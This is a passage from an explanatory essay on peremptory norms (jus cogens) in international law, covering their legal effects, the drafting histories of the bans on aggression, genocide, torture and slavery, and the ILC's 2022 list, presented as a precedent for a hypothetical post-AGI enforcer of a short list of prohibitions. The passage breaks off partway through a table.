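# Peremptory norms of international law as a precedent for a short universal list of prohibitions

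## What is a peremptory norm, and what legal effect does it have?

A peremptory norm is a rule of international law that no state may set aside, whether by treaty, by contrary practice or by refusing to accept it. Lawyers also use the Latin name jus cogens, "compelling law". The few such norms include the bans on genocide, aggression, slavery and torture. They are a precedent for a hypothetical authority that some writers propose for the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work). This authority, called a minimal enforcer here, would have overwhelming power, but it would only enforce a short list of prohibitions and otherwise leave people and states alone. Anyone who wants a minimal enforcer has to settle what goes on the list and who decides. Jus cogens is the nearest thing to such a list that states have agreed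 on, and they have more than half a century of experience with it.

### Consent, and the exception to it

International law has no legislature, and states make most of it by agreement. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a state can often join with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept a particular clause. Customary international law is unwritten and forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Custom binds states that never signed anything, but consent still has a limited role. A state that objects openly and consistently while a customary rule is forming is exempt from the rule for as long as it keeps objecting. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. Two states can also usually agree to set a general rule aside between themselves, which is called derogation.

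States cannot use any of these exits from a peremptory norm, which is strange in a system built on consent. The written basis for this is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties and came into force in January 1980. Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicted with a peremptory norm when the parties concluded it. The article defines a peremptory norm as one "accepted and recognized by the international community of States as a whole" as a rule "from which no derogation is permitted" and which can be modified only by a later norm "having the same character". Under Article 64, when a new peremptory norm emerges, any existing treaty that conflicts with it ends.

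Neither article lists any peremptory norms. Italy's delegate complained at the UN in 2001 that the definition was tautological, and the complaint has some merit, because a rule is peremptory if states accept that it is peremptory.

### How a rule qualifies

The fullest account of how to apply the definition is the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 conclusions with a long commentary. The Commission (ILC) is the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law and proposes how it should develop. Its conclusions do not bind states. In *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, the international lawyer Alexander Orakhelashvili regards most of the 23 as obvious restatements of the Commission's earlier work, which is mostly an advantage for a reader who wants to know the settled law.

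The International Law Commission uses a two-step test to identify a peremptory norm. First, the rule must be a norm of general international law, meaning one that applies with equal force to every state. Nearly all candidates come from custom. The Commission accepts that treaty provisions and general principles of law could also qualify, but concedes that there is little practice to support either. Second, separate evidence must show that states as a whole accept the rule not only as law but as law that allows no derogation.

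In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), a United States appeals court applied both steps to the question of whether jus cogens forbids the death penalty. The court found that abolition was not even a customary rule, so it could not be a peremptory one. It noted that only 61 countries, about 32 percent, had completely abolished the penalty.

The International Law Commission requires "a very large and representative majority of States" to accept a norm as peremptory. This means more than a simple majority, but not unanimity. The Commission declines to give a number because the states that accept the norm must also come from across regions, legal systems and cultures. One voting bloc therefore cannot create a peremptory norm alone, and one objecting state cannot block it. The commentary allows that persistent objections from several states might keep a customary rule from becoming peremptory without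 undoing the rule itself. The Commission does not say how many objectors this would take.

Only the views of states count towards the majority, though campaigners and scholars may influence those views. Evidence of them can come from government statements, legal opinions, constitutions, statutes, decisions of national courts or votes on UN resolutions. In a 2012 case between Belgium and Senegal, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the ban on torture is peremptory. It cited treaties and UN resolutions, the domestic law of almost all states, and how regularly governments and international bodies denounce torture.

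The International Law Commission describes peremptory norms as reflecting and protecting fundamental values, but explicitly does not make this a criterion for identifying them. Showing how terrible some conduct is therefore cannot establish that a peremptory norm prohibits it. For the same reason, jus cogens cannot be read as a list of the worst possible acts. It consists of the norms that states have accepted they cannot set aside by agreement, which surely correlates with the gravity of the conduct but does not rank it.

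### What the rank does

The oldest legal effect of peremptory norms concerns treaties. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is made is entirely void, so a court cannot strike out the offending clause and keep the rest. The parties must also undo, as far as possible, whatever they did in reliance on that clause. If a treaty was lawful when made but conflicts with a peremptory norm that emerged later, past acts stand. The clauses that do not conflict with the norm can also survive if they work separately, were not essential to the parties' consent, and would not produce an unjust result.

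States have hardly ever used this power. The International Law Commission collects the scraps of practice that exist:

- The Netherlands, speaking at the UN in 1963, gave the Munich Agreement of 1938, which handed part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, as one of the few treaties that had come to count as contrary to international public order.
- In December 1979 the US State Department's legal adviser wrote that the treaty between the Soviet Union and Afghanistan would be void if it really did support the Soviet intervention there.
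- In 1993 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered an old agreement between the Netherlands and the Saramaka, a community in Suriname, who had undertaken to capture escaped slaves and return them to slavery. If the agreement was a treaty at all, the court held, jus cogens made it void.

Some scholars have asked whether Article 53 has any practical effect. The Commission replies that states do not conclude treaties that conflict with peremptory norms. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the rule restrains anyone, because a government that plans a conquest or a torture programme rarely needs a treaty to carry it out. The effects of peremptory norms outside treaty law probably matter more.

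Persistent objection can exempt a state from an ordinary customary rule, but not from a peremptory norm. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights applied this principle to the United States in 2002, in the case of Michael Domingues, whom a Nevada court had sentenced to death for murders he committed at 16. The Commission found a peremptory norm against executing people for crimes they committed as minors, and held that such norms bind states "irrespective of protest, recognition or acquiescence". Its report was not legally binding, as is common in this field. Similarly, a state can enter a reservation to a treaty clause, but the peremptory norm behind the clause still applies. States also cannot create a duty that conflicts with a peremptory norm through new custom, a unilateral promise or an international organisation. The International Law Commission extends the rule on international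 organisations to binding decisions of the UN Security Council, despite doubts from some of the Council's permanent members.

A state also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. A state that breaks an ordinary rule can sometimes escape responsibility, for example by pleading necessity, which means arguing that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In the investment arbitration *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal had to consider a plea of necessity because no peremptory norm was at stake. In another investment arbitration, *von Pezold v. Zimbabwe* (2015), the tribunal refused to let Zimbabwe plead necessity for racial discrimination. It did not call the ban on racial discrimination peremptory, but it relied on the ILC's rule about peremptory norms. Even a state that has suffered the same wrong cannot use that as an excuse, so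 in the ILC's example, one genocide cannot justify a counter-genocide.

Finally, a serious breach of a peremptory norm, meaning a gross or systematic failure to comply, creates duties for states that had no part in it. They must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful, must not help to maintain it, and must cooperate through lawful means to end it. The duty of non-recognition is the best established. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council called on all states not to recognise the annexation, and in 2002 Britain's House of Lords refused to give legal validity to acts that resulted from the invasion. The duty to cooperate is newer. In 2001 the International Law Commission doubted whether it was yet part of customary law, but by 2022 it had concluded that international law recognises the duty. The means must be lawful because a breach of a peremptory norm does not entitle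 anyone to break other rules in response.

### A treaty to divide a neighbour

Suppose states A and B sign a treaty to conquer their neighbour C and divide its territory, and the treaty includes a chapter on sharing the water of a border river. Because the ban on aggression is peremptory, the whole treaty is void from the start, including the river chapter. If B then decides not to invade, A has no legal claim against B for breaking its promise.

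Now suppose both invade anyway. A pleads necessity, arguing that disorder in C threatened its survival and left it no choice, but that plea is unavailable. A adds that it has protested for decades against any ban on force that covers its historic lands, but those protests do not exempt it. If the invaders then compel C's government to sign a treaty ceding two provinces, that treaty is also void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, because unlawful force procured it.

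A fourth state, D, now has duties although nobody has attacked it. It must not treat the two provinces as part of A, for example by signing a trade agreement with A that covers them, and it must not help A to hold them. It should still accept a birth certificate from an occupied town. The ICJ made that exception in its 1971 opinion on South Africa's illegal presence in Namibia, so that non-recognition would not hurt the people it is meant to protect. D may demand that A stop and pay reparation to C, but D can claim none for itself.

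Even so, C recovers its land only if someone makes A leave, or if years of non-recognition make the conquest enough of a burden that A gives it up. Neither C nor D can take A to the ICJ unless A has in some way accepted the court's jurisdiction.

### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

"Peremptory" describes a rule's rank, meaning whether states can contract out of it. An obligation erga omnes ("towards all") is a duty that a state owes to every other state, so any of them may object to a breach. Every peremptory norm creates obligations erga omnes, but an obligation can be erga omnes without coming from a peremptory norm. The International Law Commission gives the example of duties to preserve the environment of the high seas and the deep seabed, which an international tribunal has described as erga omnes.

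Peremptory norms also differ from human rights that governments cannot suspend in emergencies. The two can be confused because lawyers use "derogation" both for suspending a right and for contracting out of a rule. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, lets a state suspend many rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but lists some that it may never suspend. The bans on torture and slavery are on that list and are also peremptory. But the list also includes the right not to be imprisoned merely for failing to fulfil a contract, which hardly anyone would call peremptory. Conversely, the International Law Commission counts self-determination as peremptory, though Article 4 does not list it.

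International crimes concern individuals, whereas peremptory norms mainly bind states, but the two overlap heavily. Genocide can be both a breach by a state and a crime by the people who commit it, and a court can find one without the other. Some peremptory norms have no matching crime, so no international court can convict a person of "denying self-determination", for example. Piracy is a crime that any state may punish, but it is not among the eight examples of peremptory norms that the ILC annexed to its conclusions.

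### Who could enforce it

Three institutions come up constantly in this subject, and each has a narrower job than its name suggests.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides disputes between states and gives advisory opinions to UN bodies. It can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented, either in advance or for that dispute, and the International Law Commission (ILC) says that invoking a peremptory norm does not supply that consent. The Vienna Convention lets a party take a dispute over Article 53 or 64 to the ICJ, but some states joined with reservations against that procedure, and it cannot bind states outside the Convention. For other states, the ILC could only recommend a procedure. Under it, a state that thinks a rule is void should notify the others and wait at least three months before acting, except in special urgency. If another state objects, they should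 look for a settlement. If twelve months pass without one and the objector offers to go to the ICJ, the first state should not act on its claim until the court rules.

The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, tries individuals. A separate treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, established the court and gives it jurisdiction over genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It can try torture or slavery only as part of one of those crimes. The court has no police and depends on states to make arrests.

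The Security Council is the only one of the three that can order sanctions or authorise military force. It can do so only after finding a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A violation of a peremptory norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a finding. Five of the Council's fifteen members hold a permanent seat and a veto, and in practice even a clear violation does not oblige them to withhold that veto.

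No body exists to enforce jus cogens as such. It has no dedicated prosecutor, and no court has automatic jurisdiction over it, so enforcement depends on states and institutions that have the legal power to act in a given case and are willing to use it.

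## Why did the core prohibitions follow catastrophes, and what was left out to agree them?

A rule must belong to general international law before states can treat it as peremptory, so the history of the list begins with how states came to ban these acts. The catastrophe thesis, that they did so only after disasters, fits aggression and genocide fairly well, because two world wars led to the ban on aggression and the Holocaust led to the ban on genocide. It fits torture less well and slavery badly. In all four cases, states also left something out to reach agreement, often conduct that some of the negotiating governments practised or wanted to keep available.

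### War

Before 1914 a state could lawfully go to war more or less when it chose, unless it had promised otherwise by treaty. After the First World War the victors asked a commission whom they could prosecute, and for what. In the *1919 Commission Report on War Responsibility (excerpts)* (1919), the commission wrote that history would condemn a premeditated war of aggression, but that such a war was not "directly contrary to positive law". States had set up institutions at The Hague to settle disputes peacefully, but using them was optional, so a state that ignored them had broken no rule. The commission also worried that an inquiry into the war's origins would have to cover many years and several countries, and that meanwhile witnesses would disappear and offenders might escape. It saw no basis for a criminal charge even in the invasion of Belgium, whose neutrality Germany was bound by treaty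 to protect. It recommended a formal condemnation, and criminal penalties for future cases.

The Treaty of Versailles accused the former German emperor only of "a supreme offence against international morality". Britain and France had wanted to go further. In *80 Years After Nuremberg's Foundational Moment*, the law professor Claus Kreß (2026) blames the Americans, saying that President Woodrow Wilson hesitated to make aggression a crime and his Secretary of State rejected the idea outright. According to the Peace Palace Library in The Hague, the treaty called for the Allies to ask the Netherlands to surrender the emperor for trial. The Dutch refused, and he was never tried.

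The next attempt began in 1927, when France offered to renounce war with the United States. Frank Kellogg, the US Secretary of State, proposed extending the offer to all the principal powers. The parties to the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928), usually called the Kellogg-Briand Pact, condemned "recourse to war for the solution of international controversies" and renounced it as an instrument of national policy. By 1939 the pact bound 63 states, including Germany, Italy and Japan.

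The pact's two main articles contain no exceptions, because governments put the exceptions in diplomatic notes. Edwin Borchard (1929), in *The Kellogg Treaties Sanction War*, an address he gave ten days before the signing, listed exceptions for self-defence, with each state free to decide when it applied, and for wars under the League of Nations Covenant, the Locarno treaties and France's alliances. Britain also kept freedom of action in "certain regions of the world", which it did not name. Borchard found it difficult to think of any war in the previous century that these exceptions would not cover. France had offered to renounce only "wars of aggression". The British foreign secretary had already called one attempted definition of aggression "a trap for the innocent and a signpost for the guilty", and Kellogg thought that defining it would nearly destroy the treaty's value.

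Bunck and Fowler (2019) concede in *The Kellogg-Briand Pact* that the pact failed to stop wars, but they defend it as an early attempt at multilateralism that later provided much of the legal basis for the prosecutions after 1945.

States wrote the present rule into the United Nations Charter in June 1945. Under Article 2(4), members may not threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. "Force" is wider than "war", so the rule applies even when a government has not declared war. The rule does not cover economic pressure, because the other delegations rejected Brazil's proposal to include it.

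The ban on force has two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and the defending state must report to the Council at once. The Council can also authorise force itself. This is an improvement on 1928, when each state was the sole judge of its own self-defence. But a permanent member can still veto any Council decision that its own war is not defensive.

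### The Nuremberg judgment

The UN Charter prohibited force between states but did not make anyone a criminal for using it. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union took that step in August 1945, when they agreed a charter for the tribunal that would try the German leaders at Nuremberg. Time's *WAR CRIMES Definition* reported three categories of crime: crimes against peace (planning or waging aggressive war), violations of the laws of war, and crimes against humanity. The negotiators took the name "crime against peace" from a book by the Soviet jurist Aron Trainin, according to the minutes in *Defining International Aggression*. They did not define aggression, and Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, admitted at the trial that this was perhaps a weakness.

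The defence objected that the charge was retroactive. When the defendants acted, it argued, no state had made aggressive war a crime, no statute had defined it or fixed a penalty, and no court existed to try it. Britain's chief prosecutor, Sir Hartley Shawcross, replied on 4 December 1945. His argument, in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT* (1945), runs roughly as follows:

- States had outlawed war in 1928. It would be absurd if a breach that killed millions led only to a claim for damages.
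- International law already punished individuals for piracy and war crimes, so there was nothing new in holding people, as well as states, responsible.
- The Nuremberg charter therefore created a court and not a crime. Punishing a man for something that was no crime when he did it is different from punishing him for a crime that no court could try at the time.
- The victors made up the overwhelming majority of the world's nations, and any new law they had made was a precedent "operative against all, including themselves".

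The move from "outlawed" to "criminal" is the weak point. States can prohibit something without making it a crime, and the League and Pan-American declarations of 1927 and 1928 that called aggressive war a crime were not binding treaties. Kreß, who admires the judgment, accepts that the pact of 1928 did not criminalise aggression and that the charge was partly an innovation, though he thinks the German leaders had enough warning. The judges agreed with the prosecution about the pact, but they first argued that the rule against retroactive punishment is a principle of justice, and that it is not unjust to punish people who attacked their neighbours in defiance of treaties and must have known that this was wrong. That argument is probably better, but it defends the punishment as fair without showing that the crime already existed.

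The choice of defendants is harder to justify. In 1933 the Soviet Union signed a convention with Poland, Estonia, Latvia and others that defined aggression. It then invaded Poland and Finland in 1939 and annexed the Baltic states in 1940. At Nuremberg, Jackson cited the convention as one of the most authoritative sources on the subject. Kreß thinks there was ample reason to charge Stalin and his circle, but accepts that this was politically impossible. The Nuremberg charter covered only the European Axis, and the Soviet judge, Iona Nikitchenko, had helped to negotiate it. In his opening speech Jackson (1945), in *Excerpts from the Nuremberg Opening Statement*, called the trial one of the greatest tributes "that Power has ever paid to Reason". This is a fair description of the decision to try the prisoners instead of shooting them, but less fair as a description of who was on trial. States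 did not agree a definition of the crime of aggression for a permanent court until 2010.

### Genocide

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish lawyer, proposed in 1933 that states make it an international crime to destroy racial, religious or social groups, but they did not. In 1944, after most of Europe's Jews had been murdered, he published a book with a new word for the crime, "genocide", and within four years states had adopted a treaty against it.

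William Schabas explains in *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* that the immediate reason for the Genocide Convention was a gap in the Nuremberg judgment. The tribunal tied crimes against humanity to the war, so it did not convict anyone of them for the persecution of Jews in Germany before September 1939. Cuba, India and Panama asked the UN General Assembly to declare that genocide was a crime in peacetime too, and that any state could prosecute it. The Assembly's resolution 96(I), of December 1946, affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law, but did not settle whether this applied in peacetime or whether any state could prosecute it. The resolution described genocide as a crime committed against "racial, religious, political and other groups".

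The Genocide Convention of 9 December 1948 settled the first question by covering peace as well as war. It defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. This intent separates genocide from other mass killing. Someone who murders thousands of people from one ethnic group to seize their land has not committed genocide unless they also intended to destroy the group, and international courts have since made that intent hard to prove.

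The UN's legal committee, which negotiated the final text, made four important cuts:

- Political groups went out after first going in. The committee voted 29 to 3 to protect them, then 22 to 6 to exclude them. The United States had been their main supporter, but it asked for the change because it had concluded that many states would otherwise reject the treaty. Eastern European and some Latin American governments had objected that political groups lacked stability, and some delegates said that protecting them would hamper action against subversion.
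- Cultural genocide, meaning the deliberate destruction of a group's language, religion or culture, lost by 25 votes to 16. The Soviet Union and Poland had pressed for it. France and Britain opposed it, and the committee was uneasy about how it would affect the treatment of minorities. The transfer of children is the one part that survived.
- A proposal to cover measures that drive a group's members from their homes failed by a wide margin. Judges have since relied on that vote to keep most "ethnic cleansing" outside the definition.
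- The committee refused to let every state prosecute. Trials could take place only where the crime happened or in an international court, and no such court existed.

The General Assembly then adopted the Convention unanimously, with 56 states voting. The vote probably would not have been unanimous if the draft had still protected political groups, given how the Soviet Union and several other members treated their opponents. Without that protection, a government can kill a very large number of people as class enemies without committing genocide under the treaty.

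Schabas thinks later law has filled the gaps more or less satisfactorily, because since the 1990s crimes against humanity have covered peacetime and a broad range of victims. He is probably right about the prosecution of individuals. But the Genocide Convention also obliges states to prevent genocide and lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice. The law of crimes against humanity developed without a comparable treaty, so it still matters whether a massacre meets the narrower definition of genocide.

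### Torture

Torture was already illegal under international law when the campaign against it began. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the Covenant of 1966 both prohibit it. Campaigners in the 1970s wanted states to accept duties that would make the ban effective.

Amnesty International's *‘No safe haven for torturers’* (2014) traces the effort behind the Convention against Torture to 1973, when Augusto Pinochet seized power in Chile and thousands of accounts of torture began to emerge. Amnesty launched its first global campaign against torture that year and published a 225-page survey of the practice. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration in 1975, Sweden drafted a treaty, and a working group negotiated it from 1978 to 1984. The Assembly adopted the Convention without a vote on 10 December 1984.

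Article 1 defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe physical or mental pain for a purpose such as getting information, punishing, intimidating or discriminating. Two other parts of the definition narrow it. First, a public official, or someone acting in an official capacity, must inflict the pain, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. A criminal gang that tortures a rival therefore falls outside the Convention, unless officials knew and did nothing. Second, the definition excludes pain that arises only from "lawful sanctions". Read literally, this would let a state legalise flogging or amputation by writing it into its penal code. Karapetyan argues that the clause has undermined the definition's universality, and points to judicial corporal punishment in several former British colonies and in states with legal systems based on sharia. In a 1997 passage reproduced by the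 Case Matrix Network, Sir Nigel Rodley, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on Torture, tried to limit the exclusion by arguing that it covers only sanctions "widely accepted as legitimate by the international community". The UN's Committee against Torture has taken a similar view, but neither it nor Rodley could change the text.

Hans Danelius, who co-wrote a handbook on the treaty, writes in *Convention against Torture* that the negotiators argued at length over the definition of torture, which states should try torturers, and international supervision. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the Working Group on a Draft Convention against Torture* (1982) records the dispute over whether every party should have to prosecute or extradite torturers found on its territory, wherever they had acted. Opponents worried about fabricated evidence and political abuse. One delegation thought the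 rule would apply only in "the improbable case" of a torturer leaving a country where he was safe for one that might arrest him. Another replied that a state whose policy is torture will not prosecute its own officials, so leaving the matter to that state amounted to doing nothing. The supporters won, and a case of the kind the first delegation had called improbable arose in 1998, when Pinochet travelled to London for medical treatment and was arrested.

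They got less on supervision. The Convention set up the Committee against Torture and requires every party to send it periodic reports. But a state may opt out of the Committee's power to investigate systematic torture, and the Committee can hear complaints from individuals or other states only if the state concerned has agreed.

The ban on torture is absolute, and the treaty expressly rules out war or any other emergency as a justification. This was a surprising success, and *The Drafting History of Article 2 of the Convention Against Torture* (Cherneva, 2012) sets out to explain how the absolute ban survived security arguments for exceptions. States may have found an absolute rule easier to accept partly because the definition of torture was narrow and much of the supervision was optional.

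A narrow definition can also be narrowed later. In 2002 the White House asked the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, what interrogators abroad could do. The office's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), issued on 1 August, classed physical pain as torture only if it matched the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The lawyers took that threshold from American health-benefit statutes, which mention severe pain as a sign of a medical emergency. They also advised that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain was, in theory, not guilty unless the pain was his precise objective, although they expected a jury to infer that it was. Mental suffering counted as torture only if it caused harm lasting months or even years.

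Besides defining torture narrowly, the memorandum argued that necessity or self-defence might excuse interrogators, and that prosecuting them might unconstitutionally restrict the president's power to conduct a war. The Convention rejects justifications of that kind. The Justice Department withdrew the memorandum in June 2004 and disowned the organ-failure test in a replacement opinion that December. Still, for almost two years the government of a state that had joined the treaty worked from an official reading that excluded much of what most people would call torture.

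### Slavery

Slavery is the test case for the claim that prohibitions follow catastrophes, because no single disaster preceded the ban. *Slavery Convention*, by the legal historian Jean Allain, cites an estimate that traders took 12.5 million people from Africa to the Americas between 1501 and 1866. For most of that time European lawyers agreed that slavery was contrary to nature but lawful among nations. If mass suffering were enough to produce a prohibition, states would have banned slavery centuries earlier.

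Allain gives the first major role to the enslaved, whose rebellion in the French colony of Saint-Domingue led to Haiti's independence in 1804. He treats the European powers' 1815 declaration against the slave trade at the Congress of Vienna as a result of the rebellion. That seems incomplete, since a mass campaign in Britain had already persuaded Parliament to abolish the British trade in 1807, and Britain then pressed other governments to follow. But both explanations involve people organising against an old practice, and neither depends on a new catastrophe.

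The slave trade continued after the declaration of 1815. Over the following decades Britain negotiated treaties that allowed warships to search suspected slave ships, and its navy was strong enough to enforce them. In 1845 Parliament authorised the seizure of Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's agreement, and Brazil suppressed the trade in 1850 after British warships had entered its ports. By the end of the century the Atlantic trade was over, and in 1890 a conference in Brussels agreed measures against the trade off East Africa.

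There was no general treaty against slavery itself until the *Slavery Convention* (1926). It defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The definition is broad because it depends on how one person treats another, and states used it again in 1998 for the International Criminal Court. The drafters compromised on the duties instead. Parties had to suppress the slave trade, but they needed to abolish slavery only "progressively and as soon as possible". They could still impose forced labour for public purposes, which colonial governments relied on for roads and railways. They could also exclude any of their territories from the treaty, and British India excluded all the princely states and parts of Burma and Assam from the duty to abolish slavery. Meanwhile, Ethiopia had faced a proposal for outside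 supervision because of its slave trade, and Liberia's president had to resign because of a League inquiry in 1930.

In a second treaty in 1956, states removed the delay for slavery but kept it for debt bondage, serfdom, forced marriage and the exploitation of children. The Universal Declaration had already forbidden "servitude" outright, so the negotiators deleted that word from the text and called these four practices "practices similar to slavery".

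### When did a disaster matter?

The ban on genocide is the best evidence that catastrophes led to the core prohibitions. Lemkin made much the same case for outlawing the destruction of groups before and after the Holocaust, but governments took it up only afterwards. For aggression, catastrophe was not enough, since the victors of the First World War declined to make starting a war a crime. The criminal charge also needed victors who agreed on it, had a legal text to base it on and could impose it. By 1945 the United States had gone from opposing such a charge to supporting it, the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 had renounced war, and the victors occupied Germany and held most of its surviving leaders.

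The Genocide Convention depended less on the great powers. Three states outside that group started the process and the General Assembly completed it by a vote, though the convention filled a gap left by the Nuremberg trial. Britain's navy did much of the work of imposing the ban on slavery, a role like that of the victorious armies in 1945. Nobody could impose the torture convention in this way. Chile's repression was terrible, but it was one of many such cases in the 1970s and far smaller in scale than a world war. It drew attention, which campaigners and a few governments turned into a treaty over eleven years.

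Many disasters have led to no comparable rule. In 1915 Britain, France and Russia denounced the massacres of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire as crimes against humanity, and a treaty of 1920 provided for trials. But Turkish nationalists won the war that followed, and the peace of 1923 came with an amnesty. Government policy caused famines that killed millions of people in the Soviet Union in the early 1930s and tens of millions in China around 1960, but neither famine led to a separate ban on causing famine in peacetime. No outside power was in a position to demand one. The Nuremberg judgment did not condemn the bombing of cities, which both sides had done, and states did not expressly prohibit area bombing until a treaty of 1977. Hiroshima did not lead to a peremptory norm against nuclear weapons either.

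Four prohibitions are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the twentieth century had so many disasters that almost any rule adopted in it would have followed one. The most defensible version of the thesis is probably that a disaster briefly makes governments willing to accept a rule they would otherwise refuse, if somebody has a draft ready and no state with the power to block it feels threatened. Jackson's *Nuremberg in Retrospect* (1949) suggests how brief that period can be. He thought inertia and suspicion between states were already so great that, if the legal basis of Nuremberg was invalid, he could foresee no time when anyone would be punishable for starting a war. The torture convention is some evidence that he was too pessimistic about lawmaking without a war, although its parties could decline most of the supervision.

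## Who decided which norms are on the list, and which are disputed?

States created the category of peremptory norms at the conference that negotiated the Vienna Convention, and they accepted it before they had agreed which rules belonged in it. None of the treaties behind the core prohibitions describes its own rule as peremptory. The International Law Commission (ILC), whose members sit as individual experts, later drew up the list that lawyers now cite. Governments have commented on that list and argued about it, but they have never voted on its eight norms one by one.

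### A rank without a list

The conference worked from the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). In its commentary, the Commission called the UN Charter's law on the use of force "a conspicuous example" of jus cogens. Some members wanted the article itself to give examples, such as treaties to use force unlawfully, to trade in slaves, or to commit piracy or genocide. Others suggested treaties that violate human rights, the equality of states or self-determination. The Commission left examples out of the article because it feared that naming some norms would cause misunderstanding about the rest.

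The Commission's view of the norms other than the ban on force is therefore unclear. Dire Tladi, the South African lawyer who led the Commission's later study of the subject, writes in *Fourth report on peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2019) that the Commission most likely took no position on them. In 2001 the Commission nevertheless treated the 1966 suggestions as examples it had already accepted. It even cited the old commentary for racial discrimination and apartheid, neither of which that commentary mentions.

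Developing and communist states pressed hardest for jus cogens at Vienna, according to Scheuner's *Conflict of Treaty Provisions with a Peremptory Norm of General International Law* (1969). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Reining in the "Unruly Horse" of Jus Cogens* explains that many African and Asian governments wanted a way out of disadvantageous treaties that colonial powers had imposed on them. A legal committee of Asian and African governments, now called AALCO, thought it beyond dispute that a treaty setting up a colonial regime would be void and that older treaties of this kind would also lose their validity.

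Most Western governments accepted the principle but feared that states would use it as a pretext for leaving inconvenient treaties. Madagascar and Uruguay shared this fear, so the split was not purely between Western and non-Western governments. France and Norway asked which rules qualified as peremptory and who would decide. West Germany's delegate compared the article to a penal code that punished crimes without saying which acts were crimes.

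Britain proposed that protocols to the convention name the peremptory norms from time to time, so that states would write the list themselves, but it later withdrew the plan. The United States wanted a norm to count as peremptory only if the world's national and regional legal systems recognised it in common. The conference rejected this by 57 votes to 24, with 7 abstentions. A proposal by Finland, Greece and Spain shaped the phrase "international community of States as a whole" in the definition. In 1969 the conference adopted the article, with an improved definition but no list, by 87 votes to 8, with 12 abstentions.

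The question of who would judge nearly sank the convention. In 1968 many of the newer states refused any duty to go to court, which Scheuner called a serious gap. A proposal for compulsory settlement of disputes then failed in May 1969 because it fell short of a two-thirds majority. Nigeria and nine other states put together a compromise:

- If two parties disagreed about whether a treaty conflicted with a peremptory norm and found no solution within twelve months, either could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ).
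- Disputes about other defects in a treaty, such as fraud or error, would go only to conciliation, which does not bind the parties.
- The conference would issue a declaration in favour of wider participation in the convention, which the communist states wanted because the usual formula for joining UN treaties excluded East Germany and others.

The compromise passed by 61 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The next day the conference adopted the whole convention by 79 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, as the American Society of International Law's print of the *Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) records. France cast the only vote against. According to a document from Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies, France stayed out of the convention because it found jus cogens imprecise and a threat to stable legal relations, and Belgium delayed joining for years over its article on jus cogens.

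Some ILC members argued in 2018 that the court clause had been a condition for agreeing to peremptory norms. This is probably true of several Western governments, though the conference had voted for the article on jus cogens before it settled the clause. States have rarely used the clause. The Democratic Republic of the Congo invoked it against Rwanda, but the ICJ held in 2006 that it did not apply because the treaties in question were older than the Vienna Convention.

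### The eight norms of 2022

In 2022 the International Law Commission (ILC) annexed a list of eight norms to its conclusions. Six prohibit aggression, genocide, slavery, torture, crimes against humanity (murder, deportation and similar acts in a widespread or systematic attack on civilians), and racial discrimination together with apartheid. The other two are "the basic rules of international humanitarian law" (the law on conduct in war) and the right of self-determination (a people's right to decide its own political status). The annex does not rank the eight norms.

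The International Law Commission admits that it did not apply its own two-step test to any of the eight norms on its list. It only collected norms it had previously called peremptory, in its earlier wording, and did not try to define what each one covers. It explained that properly testing even a few candidates would have required a detailed study of each.

The Commission's members had disagreed for years about whether to have a list. Supporters thought it would be useful and would show how the test works, but the annex cannot show this because nobody applied the test. Opponents feared that readers would take any omission as a rejection. Governments were divided too. The Netherlands opposed a list but suggested that, if the Commission insisted on one, it should simply refer to the examples it had given in 2001. Tladi built his proposal on that suggestion.

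He also briefly surveyed the evidence for each norm, and assumed that all eight passed the first step of the test, which is that a rule must apply to every state. For aggression he found plenty of support, including statements by Ghana, Kenya, Uruguay and the Soviet Union at Vienna, and a 2005 German ruling on a man who had refused an order because of the Iraq war. But some of the best-known authority is circular. In 1986 the ICJ quoted the Commission's 1966 remark about the use of force, without clearly adopting it. In 2001 the Commission cited the court's position in that case as evidence that the norm is peremptory.

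### What came and went

The International Law Commission's earlier lists vary partly because they had different purposes. The 1976 draft, for example, concerned especially serious wrongs by states, although the Commission now counts it among its references to peremptory norms.

| Text | Which of the eight it named | What else it named |
|---|---|---|
| 1966, commentary on treaties | Force contrary to the Charter, genocide, the slave trade, self-determination | Piracy, equality of states, human rights in general |
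| 1976, draft on state responsibility | Aggression, genocide, slavery, apartheid, self-determination | Massive pollution of the air or seas |
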